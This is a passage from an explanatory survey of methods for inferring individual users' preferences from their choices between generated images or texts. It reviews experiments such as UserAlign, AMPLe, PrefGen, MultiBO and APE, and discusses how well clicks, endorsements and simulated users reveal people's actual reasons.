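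After each choice, the interface collects comments by showing three statements such as "You aren't into action intensity." It picks the dimensions on which the two films differ most, relative to how much films usually differ on them. It bases the wording only on the films in that choice, so someone who picks a very tense thriller over a gentle comedy may read that they love suspense, even if something else drew them to the thriller.

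The researchers tested two ways for users to respond to the statements. In the first, the user affirms or removes each statement, and removed statements count as zero. In the second, the user can move each statement to any of five levels, which for films range from "prefer to skip" to "love".

### Two experiments on films and moral dilemmas

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two experiments after publicly registering their hypotheses. In one, 450 people recruited online read moral dilemmas and chose the more ethical or understandable of two actions. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Everyone made 20 choices. A third of each group only made choices, a third could also affirm or remove the program's inferences, and a third could also change the level of those inferences.

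To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted a model to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for each choice. For people who only made choices, they compared the ten named dimensions with a *random projection*, which reduces the embedding to ten arbitrary combinations of its numbers. For the other groups, they compared the named dimensions with and without the user's edits.

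| Experiment | What the model gained | Change in accuracy, tuned settings (points) | Change in accuracy, live settings (points) | Preference for the edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Named dimensions | +8.1 | +7.3 | – |
| Dilemmas | Affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films | Named dimensions | +6.8 | +4.6 | – |
| Films | Affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
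| Films | Choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

The two accuracy columns use different settings for how heavily the model counts the edits and how strongly it discourages large weights. The researchers chose the tuned settings using some participants' data and measured accuracy on other participants. The live settings ran in participants' browsers, and the researchers had chosen them to keep the previews cautious. With the live settings, the gain from edits was statistically significant only for affirming or removing inferences about dilemmas.

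The named dimensions clearly beat the random projection, but that is a weak baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten directions along which the embeddings vary most, a standard statistical summary that involves no language model and no names. The named dimensions did better than these directions on dilemmas and about equally well on films. So at least for films, most of the 6.8 points may come from choosing a sensible ten-number summary, which makes them weak evidence that the names match people's reasons.

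The edits helped most when the program had only a few choices to learn from, and helped less as it got more. This is encouraging for programs like the poster one, whose user will probably click three or four times and leave. If the program displays "You like hand-drawn images" and the user removes that statement, the edit could replace several more comparisons between posters.

### What an endorsement proves

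At the end of the session, each participant in the editing groups compared two summaries of their own tastes, one from the model that used their edits and one from the model that did not. The last column of the table gives their average answer on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the summary based on edits. Participants favoured that summary on average in every group, and more strongly for films than for dilemmas.

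The people who affirmed or removed inferences about films preferred the edited summary by 1.07 and gave higher ratings to the edited model's predictions about new pairs of films. But the edits did not make the model better at predicting their choices. The change was −0.7 points, and the reported effect size implies a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so a large gain is unlikely.

One explanation is that the participants recognised their own answers. The edited summary drew on statements they had approved a few minutes earlier, and most people would find such a summary accurate. Another explanation is that the summary correctly described a lasting preference but missed the intent behind the choices. The film question asked what people wanted to watch right now, and somebody who loves suspense may still want a comedy tonight. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

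Endorsing a statement is also a selection, so the program should treat it like any other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users endorse a true statement about themselves 90% of the time, and a false but reasonable-sounding one 60% of the time because agreeing seems harmless. An endorsement then raises the probability that the statement is true from 0.50 to only 0.60, while removing the statement lowers it to 0.20. A rejection is therefore stronger evidence than an endorsement, as it is with users who accept almost any poster.

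Some evidence suggests that people are agreeable in this way. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models sway how plausible people find an answer to a question. People presumably know more about their own taste in films than about the answers to those questions, but the interface in the film experiment also filled in the program's guess in advance, which made agreeing the easiest thing to do.

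Simulations by Wojtowicz and colleagues hint at how much more people's edits could have helped. The artificial participants gave honest feedback, with a 10% chance of a mistake on each statement. With the live settings, their edits to inferences about dilemmas added 3.7 points when they affirmed or removed inferences and 5.7 when they chose levels. Real people's edits added 1.8 and 1.1 points, respectively. The researchers suggest that real people may consistently overstate or understate some of their tastes. The artificial participants were also simpler, with only two or three dimensions that mattered to them, which may explain part of the gap.

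Even a sincere and correct endorsement of a preference may be poor evidence of why the user made a particular choice. Someone can pick a thriller for its lead actor and then truthfully affirm that they love suspense. None of the ten film dimensions is about actors, so the interface gave that person no way to state the real reason.

### A common vocabulary of reasons

The ten dimensions for films differ from the ten for dilemmas, but one list might still work for everything. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to find such a list for chatbot answers. They started with 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. For each choice, they told the language model GPT-4o which answer the user had preferred and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons.

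GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct reasons. The researchers had it group these into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity was the most common reason, appearing in 48% of choices, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). One choice could have several reasons.

The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 reasons GPT-4o generated. The paper's headline result generously describes this as capturing more than 89% of the variation in preferences between people. The figure measures how compactly a language model's explanations can be summarised, not what share of people's choices the categories predict.

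Movva and colleagues first trained a small neural network, without using anyone's choices, to describe the difference between any two answers with a few features from a list of 32. A language model then named each feature. Finally, they checked which features predicted the selections, holding answer length constant. Across seven datasets, about four features per pair gave 67% of the improvement over chance that a much larger, uninterpretable model achieved. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in each dataset it covered.

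A short list of features therefore seems likely to explain many choices, but people agree less about which of those features they want. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning among users of Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but lowered it in a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. A program can use a shared list to find likely reasons for someone's choice, but it still has to learn from that person whether they want more humour or less.

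Trained specialists also differ in their preferences. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers compare the same 600 pairs of generated app screens. Two designers agreed on only 62% of pairs on average, compared with about 50% by chance. A model fine-tuned on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on everyone's, even though the shared model had 20 times as much data.

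### Is a plausible reason the user's reason?

When a language model explains a user's choice, it can draw on the options, perhaps the user's selection, and a great deal of information about people in general, but it has no access to the user's thoughts. In the pipeline of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model generates its reasons without access to anyone's choices. A model's explanation of why the user picked A is therefore a hypothesis, and stating it fluently doesn't make it more likely to be true.

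General knowledge can still be useful for setting the starting probabilities. Suppose a language model correctly judges that, of the people who choose between posters like these, 60% care only about drawing style, 20% only about warmth and 20% only about people. Picking A leaves those figures unchanged. If the user then picks the warm poster from the colour-only pair, warmth rises from 0.20 to 0.31 and drawing style falls from 0.60 to 0.52. With equal starting probabilities, warmth would have been the most probable, at 0.47. Using the language model's estimates would improve predictions on average but delay the right answer for a user who cares about colour.

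Vodrahalli and colleagues checked GPT-4o's reasons with people. They showed 50 online raters pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, told them which answer somebody else had preferred, and asked why. The six options were GPT-4o's reason, four reasons taken from elsewhere in the data, and "other", and raters could tick several. They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8%.

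This shows that the reasons are plausible to onlookers, but the people who had made the choices took no part. The alternatives were mostly reasons that GPT-4o had given for different conversations, so many of them wouldn't have fitted the pair on screen. In the lighthouse example, this is like testing whether "likes warm colours" explains picking A better than "wants clear instructions" does. It is harder to tell whether "likes warm colours" is a better explanation than "likes drawings", and raters didn't have to decide because they could tick both.

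Designers' own explanations show that a plausible reason for a choice is weak evidence of what drove it. Peng and colleagues revisited 106 pairs on which the designers had split almost evenly, and 13 designers wrote down the reasons for their choices. Some preferred light screens because they seemed legible and trustworthy, while others thought darker ones looked premium. Some liked sparse layouts that others found underpowered. A language model could write a convincing explanation for either choice on nearly any of these pairs.

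People can also make the same choice for different reasons. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) found such differences in annotators' explanations for identical labels, though it studied only a few annotators. Language models tend to lose these differences. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), annotators judged how similar two questions were and often pointed to a specific overlap between them. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on those explanations tended to write something generic instead, such as "different questions". Generic reasons are hard to dispute, but they give a program little help in deciding what to change in the next draft.

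Movva and colleagues made the most direct comparison with choosers' own accounts. Some annotators in one of their datasets had written down why they preferred an answer, and the method did not use these notes. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the note matched any of the four features that best described the difference between the answers. It found a match for 60.4% of the pairs, compared with 33.3% when the four features were picked at random from those that didn't apply to the pair.

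That is evidence that automatic descriptions often pick up what people say mattered, but the test was fairly lenient, since each note had four chances to match and a third of them matched irrelevant features. In one of the misses, an annotator chose a plot outline for a short film because it was the most structured of the answers, while the method's top feature for it was a focus on time. The outline gave a number of minutes for each part of the story, so timings may well have been the most distinctive thing about it, but they weren't the reason the annotator gave.

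The notes aren't fully reliable either, because people often give unreliable explanations of their own choices. Their explanations also depend on what they were told to look for. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 38% of annotators' explanations for choices about code mentioned how long or detailed the answer was, compared with 31% for general questions. The paper says this is probably because the instructions for code asked annotators to consider whether the answer had enough comments.

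A stricter test is whether a reason predicts choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model condense a set of choices into written principles, then checks how many of them another model can reconstruct from those principles. A reason can sound good and still fail this test. But "prefers warm colours" and "prefers drawings" would both reconstruct the choice of A, so the test can separate them only if the data include posters with one feature and not the other.

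To create those posters, the poster program could redraw A in cool colours and leave everything else alone. If the user is just as happy with the cool version, "likes warm colours" was the wrong explanation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does the equivalent for text, using prompts to make a language model change one quality of an answer, for example by replacing its jargon with everyday words. The prompt for turning a vague answer into a precise one includes an instruction to keep the length roughly the same, because otherwise a reader who picked the precise version might just have wanted a shorter or longer answer.

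Drawing style would be harder to isolate, since turning a drawing into a photograph also changes its texture, lighting and level of detail. The program could instead ask the user which features mattered. The features they leave out may be informative too. In an example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone who prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape probably doesn't care about its weight.

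## Choosing what to show next

A program that generates posters also decides which ones its user compares. Each set of outputs it shows to learn from the user's selection is a *query*. If the program chooses its queries well, each click adds to what it learned from the earlier ones, and the user needs fewer clicks.

The program should avoid questions whose answers it can already predict. If it assigns a 90% probability to the user picking a particular poster, the answer carries at most 0.47 bit of information on average. At 99%, the limit falls to 0.08 bit. The unlikely answer would provide a lot of information, but it is too rare to raise the average much.

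An even chance of either answer isn't enough, though. Users would pick each of two nearly identical posters about half the time whatever their taste, so the selection would reveal nothing. In a useful query, the program is unsure of the answer because its hypotheses disagree. The standard measure of this is the *expected information gain*:

H(average chance of picking the first output) − average of H(chance under each hypothesis)

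Here H is the binary entropy, and both averages weight each hypothesis by its current probability. Suppose again that the user who has just picked A over B cares only about warmth, only about the absence of people, or only about drawing style, each with probability 1/3.

| Next query | Chance of picking the first if only warmth matters | If only the absence of people matters | If only drawing style matters | Expected gain (bits) |
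|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B again | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Warm drawing or cool drawing, both without people | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Warm drawing with people or cool drawing without | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The last query is nearly three times as informative as the one that isolates colour. Whichever poster the user picks, the choice is strong evidence against one of the hypotheses. So changing one feature at a time makes choices easy to interpret, but it isn't always the fastest way to learn what the user wants.

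### Finding the best output in a pool

A program may not need to learn the user's whole taste if it only has to find one good output. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called UserAlign. It begins by generating a pool of outputs for the user's request. In the paper's main tests, about half the pool came from the request alone. The rest catered to interests that different users might have, such as plant-based food in a request for dinner ideas.

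Like most systems, UserAlign scores each output with a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights that best explain the selections so far, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Work out which other weights are still plausible.
3. Show the output that scores highest under the best-fitting weights, next to its strongest plausible rival. This is the output that could beat the leader by the most under any plausible weights.
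4. Discard all weights that disagree with the user's selection.

The program stops when no rival could beat the leader by more than a chosen margin, and delivers the leader.

Suppose the pool contains four posters: a warm drawing, a warm photograph, a cool drawing and a cool photograph. The user wants the warm drawing, which is also the program's first guess. A negative weight means the user dislikes the feature.

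| Query | Selection | Weights that remain plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Warm drawing or cool photograph | Warm drawing | w(warm) + w(drawn) is at least 0 |
| Warm drawing or warm photograph | Warm drawing | w(drawn) is also at least 0 |
| Warm drawing or cool drawing | Warm drawing | w(warm) is also at least 0 |

The program shows the cool photograph first because it differs most from the leader, so it could win by the largest margin. After three choices, no plausible weights rank another poster above the warm drawing, so the program stops. It has shown three of the six possible pairs and hasn't determined whether the user would prefer a warm photograph or a cool drawing, but that isn't needed to identify the favorite.

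### How UserAlign performed

Pădurean and colleagues first tested UserAlign on *simulated users*, programs that make selections in place of a person. Most were copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, each with a short persona, such as a 36-year-old who loves classic adventure games. The requests covered meals, travel, images and questions from a public dataset. An additional, simplified meals task described each dish only by how spicy and how plant-based it was.

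The *win rate* below is how often the user preferred the final output to the model's default output for the same request. The margin for stopping was zero. The comparison method showed the user random pairs and then fitted weights to the user's choices.

| Requests | Outputs in pool | Queries before stopping | UserAlign's win rate | Win rate with about as many random pairs | Win rate of a random output |
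|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 20 | 19.1 | 98.7% | 90.0% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 20.7 | 100% | 85.3% | 58.7% |
| Dataset questions | 20 | 21.1 | 96.3% | 81.6% | 51.7% |
| Images | 40 | 49.3 | 94.7% | 84.0% | 40.7% |

With a looser margin of 0.5, UserAlign needed far fewer queries. It won every comparison on meals after an average of 11.4 queries, and 84.8% of comparisons on the dataset questions after an average of 5.0.

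The researchers then recruited 960 people online, for meals and images only. Half played a persona, and the others followed their own taste. Everyone answered a fixed number of queries (10 for meals and 20 for images) and also judged the output the program would have chosen halfway through.

| Task and queries answered | Persona: UserAlign | Persona: random pairs | Own taste: UserAlign | Own taste: random pairs |
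|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, 5 | 82.5% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Meals, 10 | 89.2% | 78.3% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, 10 | 81.7% | 75.6% | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images, 20 | 90.0% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 79.2% |

UserAlign did better in every row, and a random output won less than half the time. But each figure has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so the 3.2-point gap for people judging images by their own taste could easily be due to chance. Judging by their own taste is the condition closest to the lighthouse poster. UserAlign's advantage was larger for people playing a persona, who had a written description to check each option against.

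It is also unclear how much the inferred weights helped. A much simpler program could keep whichever output the user picks and show it next to a new one from the pool. If the user never errs, this finds the best of 20 outputs in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 in 39. With a margin of zero, UserAlign needed slightly more comparisons than this for the pools of 20 and about ten more for the images. It describes each text with 64 numbers and each image with 512. With that many numbers, some plausible weights will usually favour any output that hasn't yet lost, so nearly every output has to lose a comparison before UserAlign can stop.

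Inferring weights should help more with a large pool. In a test on meals with 1,000 outputs, UserAlign's win rate with simulated users was 86.7% after 5 queries, 90.7% after 10 and 96.7% after 20, well ahead of random pairs. But this lead could come mostly from keeping the winner of each query and comparing it with a new output, which the paper doesn't test separately. Five such queries would find the best of six outputs. If the default is about as good as a typical output, the best of six should beat it six times in seven, or 85.7% of the time. The same rough estimate gives 91.7% after 10 queries and 95.5% after 20.

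### When the user makes a mistake

UserAlign discards weights after a single disagreement because it assumes every answer is free of noise. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic in short sessions about one task, where people usually have clear and stable preferences.

They also tested a version that allows for noise and has a mathematical guarantee. On meals with a margin of zero, it reached the limit of 199 questions without finishing, and its win rate was only 84.7%. This version discards weights only if they explain the selections much worse than the best-fitting weights do. For outputs described by 64 numbers, the gap in log-likelihood has to exceed about 660, and one selection can contribute at most about 3, so even 199 selections cannot rule out any weights. The strongest plausible rival is then always the output most different from the leader, so the program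 can ask about the same pair repeatedly. The poor result comes from an extremely cautious threshold and is weak evidence about more moderate ways of allowing for noise.

Treating answers as noise-free reduces the number of queries, but a single mistaken answer can lead to the wrong result. Suppose the user in the four-poster example mistakenly clicks the warm photograph on the second query. The program infers that w(drawn) is at most 0. Combined with the first answer, this means that every remaining set of weights ranks the warm photograph first. The program then stops and delivers the wrong poster, after one query fewer than it would have needed to find the right one.

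Later answers don't necessarily correct an earlier mistake. If the user picks X over Y, Y over Z and then Z over X, no weights fit all three choices. UserAlign then uses only the best-fitting weights. No other output can beat the leading one under those weights, so the program stops, even though the contradiction is clear evidence that something went wrong. If each answer is right 95% of the time, the chance of 20 answers without an error is only 36%. Many errors are harmless, for example when neither output was the best one, but a product would need to handle the others.

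*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) introduces AMPLe, a method for text. It assumes that existing scoring models can rate a response on a few qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A user's *profile* is a set of weights on these qualities that add up to one. After each choice the user makes, AMPLe multiplies the probability of every profile that agrees with the choice by 1 − γ and that of every profile that disagrees by γ, then rescales the probabilities, as in Bayes' rule. With γ between 0 and 0.5, a wrong answer makes the user's true profile less likely, whereas with γ at zero it would rule that profile out permanently.

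The same rule would let the program recover from the user's slip in the poster session. Suppose γ is 0.1 and every balance of likes and dislikes for warmth and drawing is equally likely at first. After the first selection, the probability that the user likes the warm drawing best is 0.45. The slip lowers it to 0.13. If the program repeats the question and the user answers correctly, the probability returns to exactly 0.45. The drawback is that the program has to ask more questions before it can infer any preference with confidence.

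AMPLe's update also doesn't depend on how large a utility gap each profile predicts. The usual Bradley-Terry update gives more credit to profiles that predict a large gap in favour of the chosen response. If users are more reliable than the program assumes, explaining their consistency takes larger weights. But the weights have to add up to one, so the estimate drifts towards profiles that put all their weight on a single quality. Oh and colleagues prove that the usual update can fail to find the true profile however many random queries the user answers, and that AMPLe's update converges under their assumptions.

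AMPLe picks the query whose two answers are closest to equally likely under its current probabilities. It ignores how much the two responses differ, so it can choose a pair that a person could hardly tell apart. *MAPLE* (2025), which uses a language model to help choose queries, looks for ones that are both informative and easy to answer.

### Approaching an image the user has in mind

A weighted sum is a poor description of some tastes. It implies that a user who likes warm colours always wants the warmest poster available. The *ideal-point* model instead assumes that there is a best amount of each attribute and that people prefer whichever image comes closer to it. Helbling, Rozell and colleagues (2023), in *PrefGen*, used this model to edit generated faces. Their formula for the probability of picking image a over image b is

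P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(distance from b to the ideal, squared − distance from a to the ideal, squared)))

where k describes how reliable the answers are. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 1, the user's ideal is 0.6, and k is 10, the value in most of PrefGen's tests. The user picks a poster at 0.5 over one at 0.9 with a probability of 0.69.

Each answer indicates which side of the midpoint between the two images the user's ideal is on. PrefGen therefore places the midpoint at its current estimate of the ideal and varies the images in the direction where that estimate is least certain, as in a guessing game where each answer halves the remaining range. Because PrefGen generates images on demand, it can create almost exactly the pair it needs.

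In one test, PrefGen searched for a target face among faces that varied in age and in how far they turned left or right. After 30 random queries, an average of 5.7% of other possible faces were closer to the target than PrefGen's estimate. Choosing the best query from a sample of candidates reduced this to 0.15%, and constructing the query directly reduced it to 0.003%.

Such precision is unlikely with real people. As the program gets closer to the user's ideal, the images it shows become harder to tell apart. If the user's ideal warmth is 0.76, the formula gives a probability of 0.505 that they will choose a poster at 0.8 over one at 0.7, which is close to chance. Helbling and colleagues tested noisy answers and found that performance declined gradually. But they first tuned k on about 1,000 examples at each noise level, and a program would have no such examples for a new user.

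*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiBO, a search guided by real people. It is designed for someone who has a particular image in mind, such as the street they grew up on, and can't get any closer to it by rewriting the prompt. In each of 50 rounds, the user sees four images and picks one or more that come closest.

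MultiBO changes an image by shifting, stretching and bending the image generator's internal features, using a fairly small number of settings. A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* estimates how satisfied the user would be with each combination of settings, and how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that similar settings give similar satisfaction. MultiBO generates the next four images from settings between the best so far and those with the highest expected improvement, adding some random variation so that the user has real alternatives.

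When the user picks one image, MultiBO uses the same exponential formula as for a grid. When the user can pick several, it assumes the user accepts or rejects each image separately, given that they accept at least one. Accepting two images is therefore evidence about whether both are good enough, which a single pick can't provide.

In the experiments, a person chose a real target image so that others could check the result later. With four images per round, the final image's similarity to the target after 50 rounds was 0.94 on a standard automatic measure, compared with 0.81 with two per round. Part of that gain came from showing more images in total, 200 instead of 100. Six per round helped only slightly more, and ten made the results worse. The researchers attribute this to people choosing less reliably when they have too many options.

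Thirty outside volunteers then compared the final images from eight methods and picked the two closest to the target. MultiBO had a win rate of 70.8%. The runner-up, at 31.8%, was a version that replaced the person with an automatic measure of visual similarity, which had direct access to the target. An earlier method called DEMON, also guided by a person's choices, reached 15.6%. The other five methods scored at most 11.3%, but MultiBO's lead over them means little because they were meant to produce generally appealing images and had no information about this target.

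This is fairly good evidence that selections can steer an image towards a specific target. It doesn't show how well MultiBO works when the image exists only in someone's memory, which may be vague or change as they look at the options. Even with a fixed target, the search sometimes stalled when all four images seemed equally close to it or equally far from it. MultiBO is also limited to the changes its settings allow, much as UserAlign is limited to its pool.

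### What simulated users can show

With a simulated user, researchers can compare the program's estimate with the user's true taste, which they can't do with a person. They can also repeat a session thousands of times or add a known amount of noise. Such tests work well for finding faulty algorithms and measuring how many queries a method needs when its assumptions hold.

Simulated users often obey the same assumptions as the method being tested. AMPLe's simulated users drew their answers from a Bradley-Terry model applied to the same quality scores that AMPLe used to interpret those answers. PrefGen's simulated users usually just picked the image closer to the target. Helbling and colleagues acknowledge this as a potential limitation, but consider it reasonable because people can interpret the attributes. A real user might want a poster that is either very warm or very cool but nothing in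 between. Neither a weighted sum nor a single ideal point can represent this taste, so a simulated user built from either model will never have it.

A language model with a persona is a harder test, because its answers don't come from the formula that the program inverts. But UserAlign's simulated users each followed one fixed description, with the model's randomness turned off, so they were probably much more consistent than people. This favors a method that treats answers as noise-free. Telling a model to choose like an ordinary person may not make its choices as inconsistent as a person's, because language models tend to treat people's choices as more rational than they are, as Liu and colleagues found with gambles.

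UserAlign's results suggest that tests with simulated users can overstate or understate how well a method works with real people. With simulated users, UserAlign won every comparison on meals after about 11 queries. With real people, it won 89.2% after 10 queries when they played a persona and 85.8% when they followed their own taste. On images, fitting weights to 20 random pairs gave a win rate of 77.3% with simulated users and slightly higher rates with real people.

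Simulated users don't get bored or overwhelmed unless somebody programs them to. MultiBO did worse with ten images per round than with four, but a user simulated with the exponential formula would probably have provided more information when choosing from ten. A designer who relied on that simulation could have shown too many images.

### Starting from other people's answers

All the methods so far start from scratch with each user. A program could instead use what it has learned from other people. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) do this for generated app screens in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, using the judgments of 20 people, apparently the same people as in DesignPref.

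The program treats a new user as a mixture of earlier ones. It starts by weighting all earlier users equally, then uses Bayes' rule after each answer to give more weight to those whose answers agree with the new user's. It chooses eight queries by expected information gain, and answering them takes two or three minutes. To predict a choice between two new screens, the program finds the 100 most similar pairs in its data and combines earlier users' answers to them, giving more weight to users who resemble the new one. It can therefore apply what it has learned to later requests, whereas UserAlign starts over with each one.

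To test the predictions, the researchers treated each of the 20 people in turn as the new user. Accuracy rose from 61.12% before any queries to 62.05% after eight, a gain of about one pair out of each person's 120 test pairs. The program beat the other methods, including a standard evaluator of app screens (56.5%) and GPT-5.2 with the user's eight answers as examples (56.8%), but it had most of that advantage before the new user answered any queries.

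The researchers also ran a live study with 12 new participants, who described their taste in writing and then answered the eight queries. For each of 20 requests, a language model generated 16 screens based on the written description, and the program chose one. The program's choices won 60.35% of their comparisons. When a language model chose from the same 16 screens using the written description, its choices won 50.9%. Screens generated without information about the user won 41.25%.

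The program had thousands of earlier judgments of app screens that the language model didn't have, so its gain doesn't establish that eight clicks reveal more about a person's taste than a written description does. The gain could come mostly from better predictions of what people in general like, and the earlier test suggests that much of it did. The study couldn't rule this out because it had no condition in which the program chose screens with equal weight on every earlier user.

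### How much of the gain is personal

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar comparison for images. Its system, PAMELA, predicts how much a particular person will like an image. To tune an image to that person, a language model writes 20 variations of the prompt, an image generator renders them, and PAMELA picks the image it predicts the person will like best. This repeats for up to five rounds.

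Six people whose ratings had helped train PAMELA then compared images without knowing how they had been made. Some images were tuned to the viewer and some to one of the other five. The rest were untuned originals or images tuned with standard scoring models that ignore individual taste. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 7,650 comparisons and reported the results on the Elo scale used to rank chess players.

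| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer | 1065 |
| Tuned to another participant | 1038 |
| Original | 1016 |
| Tuned with the scoring model HPSv3 | 959 |
| Tuned with the scoring model Q-Align | 922 |

Tuning an image to its viewer raised the score by 49 points over the original, while tuning it to someone else raised it by 22, so 27 points of the gain depended on whose taste PAMELA used. On the usual Elo scale, a 27-point lead means people would pick an image tuned to them over one tuned to someone else about 54% of the time. The personal gain seems real but small, and a study that compared tuned images only with the originals would have overstated it.

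PAMELA also had far more information about these six people than a few clicks would provide. It learned from ratings on a slider from bad to excellent, and participants rated about 365 images each on average, enough to rank more than 66,000 pairs. On pairs where two people disagreed, a system with one ranking for everyone would be right only half the time. PAMELA predicted 61% of these choices correctly for people in its training data, but only 55% for new people, whose tastes it had to estimate from a small number of ratings.

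## Asking about features instead of whole outputs

When two posters differ in several ways, the program can ask which difference mattered. The user can answer a feature question, such as "Do you care most about the warm colours, the absence of people or the drawing style?", without seeing another poster. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added feature questions to comparisons between driving trajectories. An open question, such as "What is the poster for?", lets the user state their intent in their own words.

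The value of an answer depends on how well people know their own reasons. In the earlier example, the user cares about just one of these three features, and each is equally likely. If users name the right feature 90% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time, an answer gives about 1.0 bit of information on average, compared with 0.35 bit from the best pair of posters. But if users name the right feature only 60% of the time, an answer gives 0.21 bit, less than showing the posters would. The two methods are equally informative when users are right just over two thirds of the time.

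### Adaptive Prompt Elicitation

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called APE that asks about one feature at a time and lets the user answer by clicking a picture. APE represents the user's intent as a list of features and values, such as "style: watercolour". The list starts with whatever the request specifies, and each answer adds an entry. The user can see and edit the list.

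To decide what to ask, APE has a language model propose features that the list doesn't cover yet. The model also imagines a range of complete intents that would fit the list so far. If half of the imagined lighthouse posters include people, APE is as unsure as it can be about people. Its score for a question is

(weight of the feature) × H(values of the feature across the imagined intents)

where H is the entropy, here over any number of options, and the weight estimates how much the feature affects the user's satisfaction. The numbers below are invented.

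| Feature | Values in the imagined posters | Entropy (bits) | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 40% drawing, 40% photograph, 20% woodcut | 1.52 | 0.9 | 1.37 |
| People | 50% none, 50% some | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Typeface | Four kinds, 25% each | 2.00 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Time of day | 90% day, 10% night | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

APE would ask about style here. It is less sure about the typeface, but the typeface matters less.

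APE then writes a prompt for each style and generates the images with the same random seed and settings, so that they differ as little as possible in other ways. The user sees them side by side with labels, and can click one or choose "Other" and type an answer. The labels make a click much easier to interpret than the choice of A over B, but they don't remove the attribution problem. A user may click the woodcut because they like its sky, and APE will record "style: woodcut" as a requirement and keep it unless the user edits the list.

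When the user asks for the finished image, a language model writes guidelines for prompting the particular image generator, then follows them to turn the list into a prompt. In one session, a 21-word request for a bedroom became a 160-word prompt after six rounds of generation.

Most of APE's benefit may come from asking questions at all. Wen and colleagues tested it on 29 professional design tasks with a language model as the simulated user. On one measure of similarity to a reference image, the original prompts scored 0.471 and automatic rewriting without questions scored 0.513. Letting a language model ask questions without APE's scoring rule raised the score to 0.596, and using the rule raised it to 0.613. The rule's clearer advantage was that the images improved more in the early rounds.

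The researchers then recruited 128 people online and gave each of them one of eight design tasks, such as a logo or a dream interior. Participants came up with their own idea and had up to 15 minutes to turn it into an image. Half used APE, and half wrote and rewrote prompts by hand. On average, APE users rated the match with their intentions at 21.84 out of 28, compared with 18.23 for the others, and needed 4.88 rounds of image generation to get a satisfactory result, rather than 8.06. The two groups' workload ratings didn't differ significantly, and APE users found 53% of its questions useful.

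Fewer rounds of generation didn't necessarily mean fewer interactions. The 64 APE users answered 676 questions, or about 11 each, and APE had to generate several more images as options for each question. The study also measured success by the users' own ratings, and seeing their answers listed as requirements may have raised those ratings. Because the study compared APE with typing prompts, it doesn't show whether questions about features work better than choices between whole images.

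### Conversation against labelled examples

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) compared questions in words with reactions to whole items. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model generates questions for a person to answer, then predicts the person's judgments from the transcript. The preregistered experiments involved 388 people and covered three domains: which online articles someone would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

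Each participant used one format for up to five minutes. In the GATE groups, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. Another group wrote a description of their preferences without help. In the article domain only, two more groups judged real articles, either picked at random or selected for variety. Everyone then judged the test items for their domain: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 possible email addresses. The researchers measured how much the session raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual judgments, with more credit for earlier gains.

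Open questions beat written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and roughly matched them for stealing bread. For articles, they also beat both groups that judged real examples. This is fairly direct evidence that conversation can be more informative than judging examples for the same amount of time. That makes sense when a taste is broad, because someone who says "I like science but not finance" has given an opinion on thousands of articles at once.

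Some of the GATE formats' advantage was speed. By the end of the five minutes, they were generally still ahead, but not always by a statistically significant margin. The email result also depended on which model made the predictions. When GPT-4o made them from the same transcripts, open questions were still ahead for articles but fell behind for email addresses.

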